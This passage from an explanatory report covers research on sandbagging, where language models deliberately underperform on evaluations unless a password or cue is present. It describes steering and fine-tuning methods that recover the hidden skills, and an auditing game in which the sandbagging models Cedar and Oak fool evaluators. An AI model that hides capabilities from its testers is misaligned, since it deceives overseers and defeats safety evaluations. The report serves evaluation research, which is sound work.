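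On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in multiple-choice scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three of Hofstätter and colleagues' models, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models trained with circuit-breaking, which diverts the activations again at every step and so undoes the edit.

This is less useful to an outside evaluator than one would expect from the numbers, because editing activations requires deeper access to the model than using a fine-tuning service does. The method also needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, and Le and colleagues got these from the password-locked models by using the password.

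### An auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who did not know. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a small Llama model on most tests unless a password came first. Oak held back only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. The red team gave some models odd habits to mislead the blue team. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model.

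| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

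In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It judged only Oak correctly and reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Prompting misled the team most, because honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, sometimes after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. The activations pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust that method enough to rely on it.

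The second phase allowed training and up to 80 more person-hours. The blue team fine-tuned models on one correct demonstration from a stronger Claude model. This raised Cedar's scores above even its password scores, which exposed it. The team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges and wrongly lowered its estimate for Oak, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, compared with 13 from the password.

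Training also improved some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. At noughts and crosses, one demonstration took most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. A jump in score is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. The cause of the jump may not matter for a safety decision, since the evaluator can use the higher score whether the model was hiding the skill or only needed an example.

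The demonstration had to match the test to expose Oak, although training on a different test helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly. Training not to refuse requests had no effect on either model. An evaluator therefore needs enough time to prepare and run a training job for each important skill.

### Do these models resemble real ones?

A password lock may be easier to break than natural sandbagging. It can depend on one simple switch, and researchers have usually trained the hidden skill shortly before locking it, which may leave the skill easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with very small models. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but they still needed few.

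Le and colleagues tested a case closer to the one that worries evaluators. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, using cues with varied wording instead of a password. The model scored 85% without a cue and 4% with one, and their steering method recovered 99% of the difference. But they still rewarded the model for failing, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if it had started sandbagging without being trained to.

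Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons its way to sandbagging may reveal this in its reasoning, which their models could not do, but it might also adapt to resist elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that activation-based detectors work better on some models than others and struggle with unfamiliar kinds of deception.

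The failures are therefore easier to generalise from than the successes. Cedar shows that a model can hide a skill from careful prompting and leave nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Cedar recovered the skill quickly after one demonstration, but the next model may not.

### The argument over access

The best-known argument for deeper access, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, came before both *The Elicitation Game* and the auditing game. According to that paper, evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they can find failures but can't rule them out. Developers train models to suppress dangerous skills, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can bring those skills back. The paper also warns that a weak audit can give the public false confidence, and that early habits of limited access may become rules.

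*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that even defences designed to withstand changes to the weights or activations are easy to undo, which supports the point about suppressed skills.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on testing through prompts alone, which examines the system as people will use it and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats such testing as the minimum for a useful audit and does not settle when evaluators need deeper access.

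If customers can't fine-tune a closed model and no known prompt brings out a hidden skill, nobody outside the company can use that skill. But someone may find a working prompt after release, the company may start selling fine-tuning, or someone may steal the weights. Evaluators who fine-tune the model before release can discover the skill before any of this happens.

Companies also worry about secrecy and misuse. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator's training data and methods for getting past safeguards could help attackers if they leaked. A malicious evaluator could also use a model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* proposes letting evaluators train and test models through a special API while the weights stay on the company's servers, but acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an API both flexible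 and secure. Alternatively, evaluators could work on the company's premises, much as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

A company that lets outside evaluators fine-tune its model has to spend staff time supervising them and may have to delay a release. Fine-tuning a large model well can also depend on settings that its developers spent weeks or months finding, so evaluators may need the company's code and advice as well as its permission. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden.

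### When prompts and tools come close

Another reply is that good prompts and tools already show most of what a capable model can do. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

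In biology, fine-tuning raised some scores a lot. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned model beat the human experts' score. But most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. An evaluator could get much of that benefit without permission to fine-tune, given a browser and a version of the model without refusal training.

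In cybersecurity, where the original model never refused, training raised scores only slightly, within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts added no more than four points. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for this kind of work.

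OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the tuned versions stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields. OpenAI thus used fine-tuning to support a decision to release the model, as well as to look for danger.

These results suggest that fine-tuning adds little when a model is well trained and is trying to do the task. They don't cover a model that is deliberately underperforming, as Oak was. An evaluator can't tell from the outside which kind of model it has, which is the best remaining argument for at least a small training run. The blue team's runs used one demonstration each and were far smaller than OpenAI's.

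### What companies have granted

Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports and company documents up to January 2026. They found that outside evaluators could usually prompt a model before its release, could sometimes see its reasoning, and often had only days to test it. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the UK institute, had a week or less.

| Kind of access | What Charnock and colleagues found by January 2026 |
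|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs before release | Common practice |
| Details of safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic had shared versions of their safeguards, known weaknesses and other details with UK and US government institutes |
| Fine-tuning, logprobs, sampling settings | Companies had offered each at some point, with examples from 2022 and 2023 |
| Activations and gradients | No known trial by outside evaluators on a closed model |
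| Time | No known case of more than 20 working days |

The survey could miss private arrangements, as its authors acknowledge. It also counts services that were open to ordinary customers, several of which providers have since closed or restricted. Evaluators who once relied on the public API for fine-tuning or logprobs now have to negotiate for access.

When a company stops offering public fine-tuning, outside evaluators also lose some support for requesting private access. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing, recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. That recommendation doesn't apply when users can't fine-tune the model, though evaluators still need to check it for hidden skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader system, with several levels of assurance and deep, secure access for independent auditors.

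### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission released its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary and meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk.

Companies that sign the code must have independent outside evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for companies that show their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and one for companies that show they couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

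Under the code, evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but the term is not defined. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as requiring, at a minimum, that evaluators can prompt the versions with the fewest safeguards and see the model's reasoning. They place fine-tuning and logprobs one level higher, in what the code calls the state of the art, and argue that companies could safely provide both today. The code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

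The wording on elicitation gives evaluators a stronger argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 as requiring at least state-of-the-art methods, and lists fine-tuning as an example. The European Commission (2025) allows less advanced methods only if they can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

The same appendix requires methods that match what potential misusers could do and that minimise deception by the model during the test. A company might argue that the first requirement excludes fine-tuning, since misusers can't fine-tune a closed model either. But the experiments favour training over prompting for meeting the second.

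A company might meet these terms by fine-tuning the model itself, but outsiders would then have to trust its account of the results. Evaluators could also supply the demonstrations, and the company could run the training on its own servers and give them access to the tuned model, much as Google's tuning service does for its customers.
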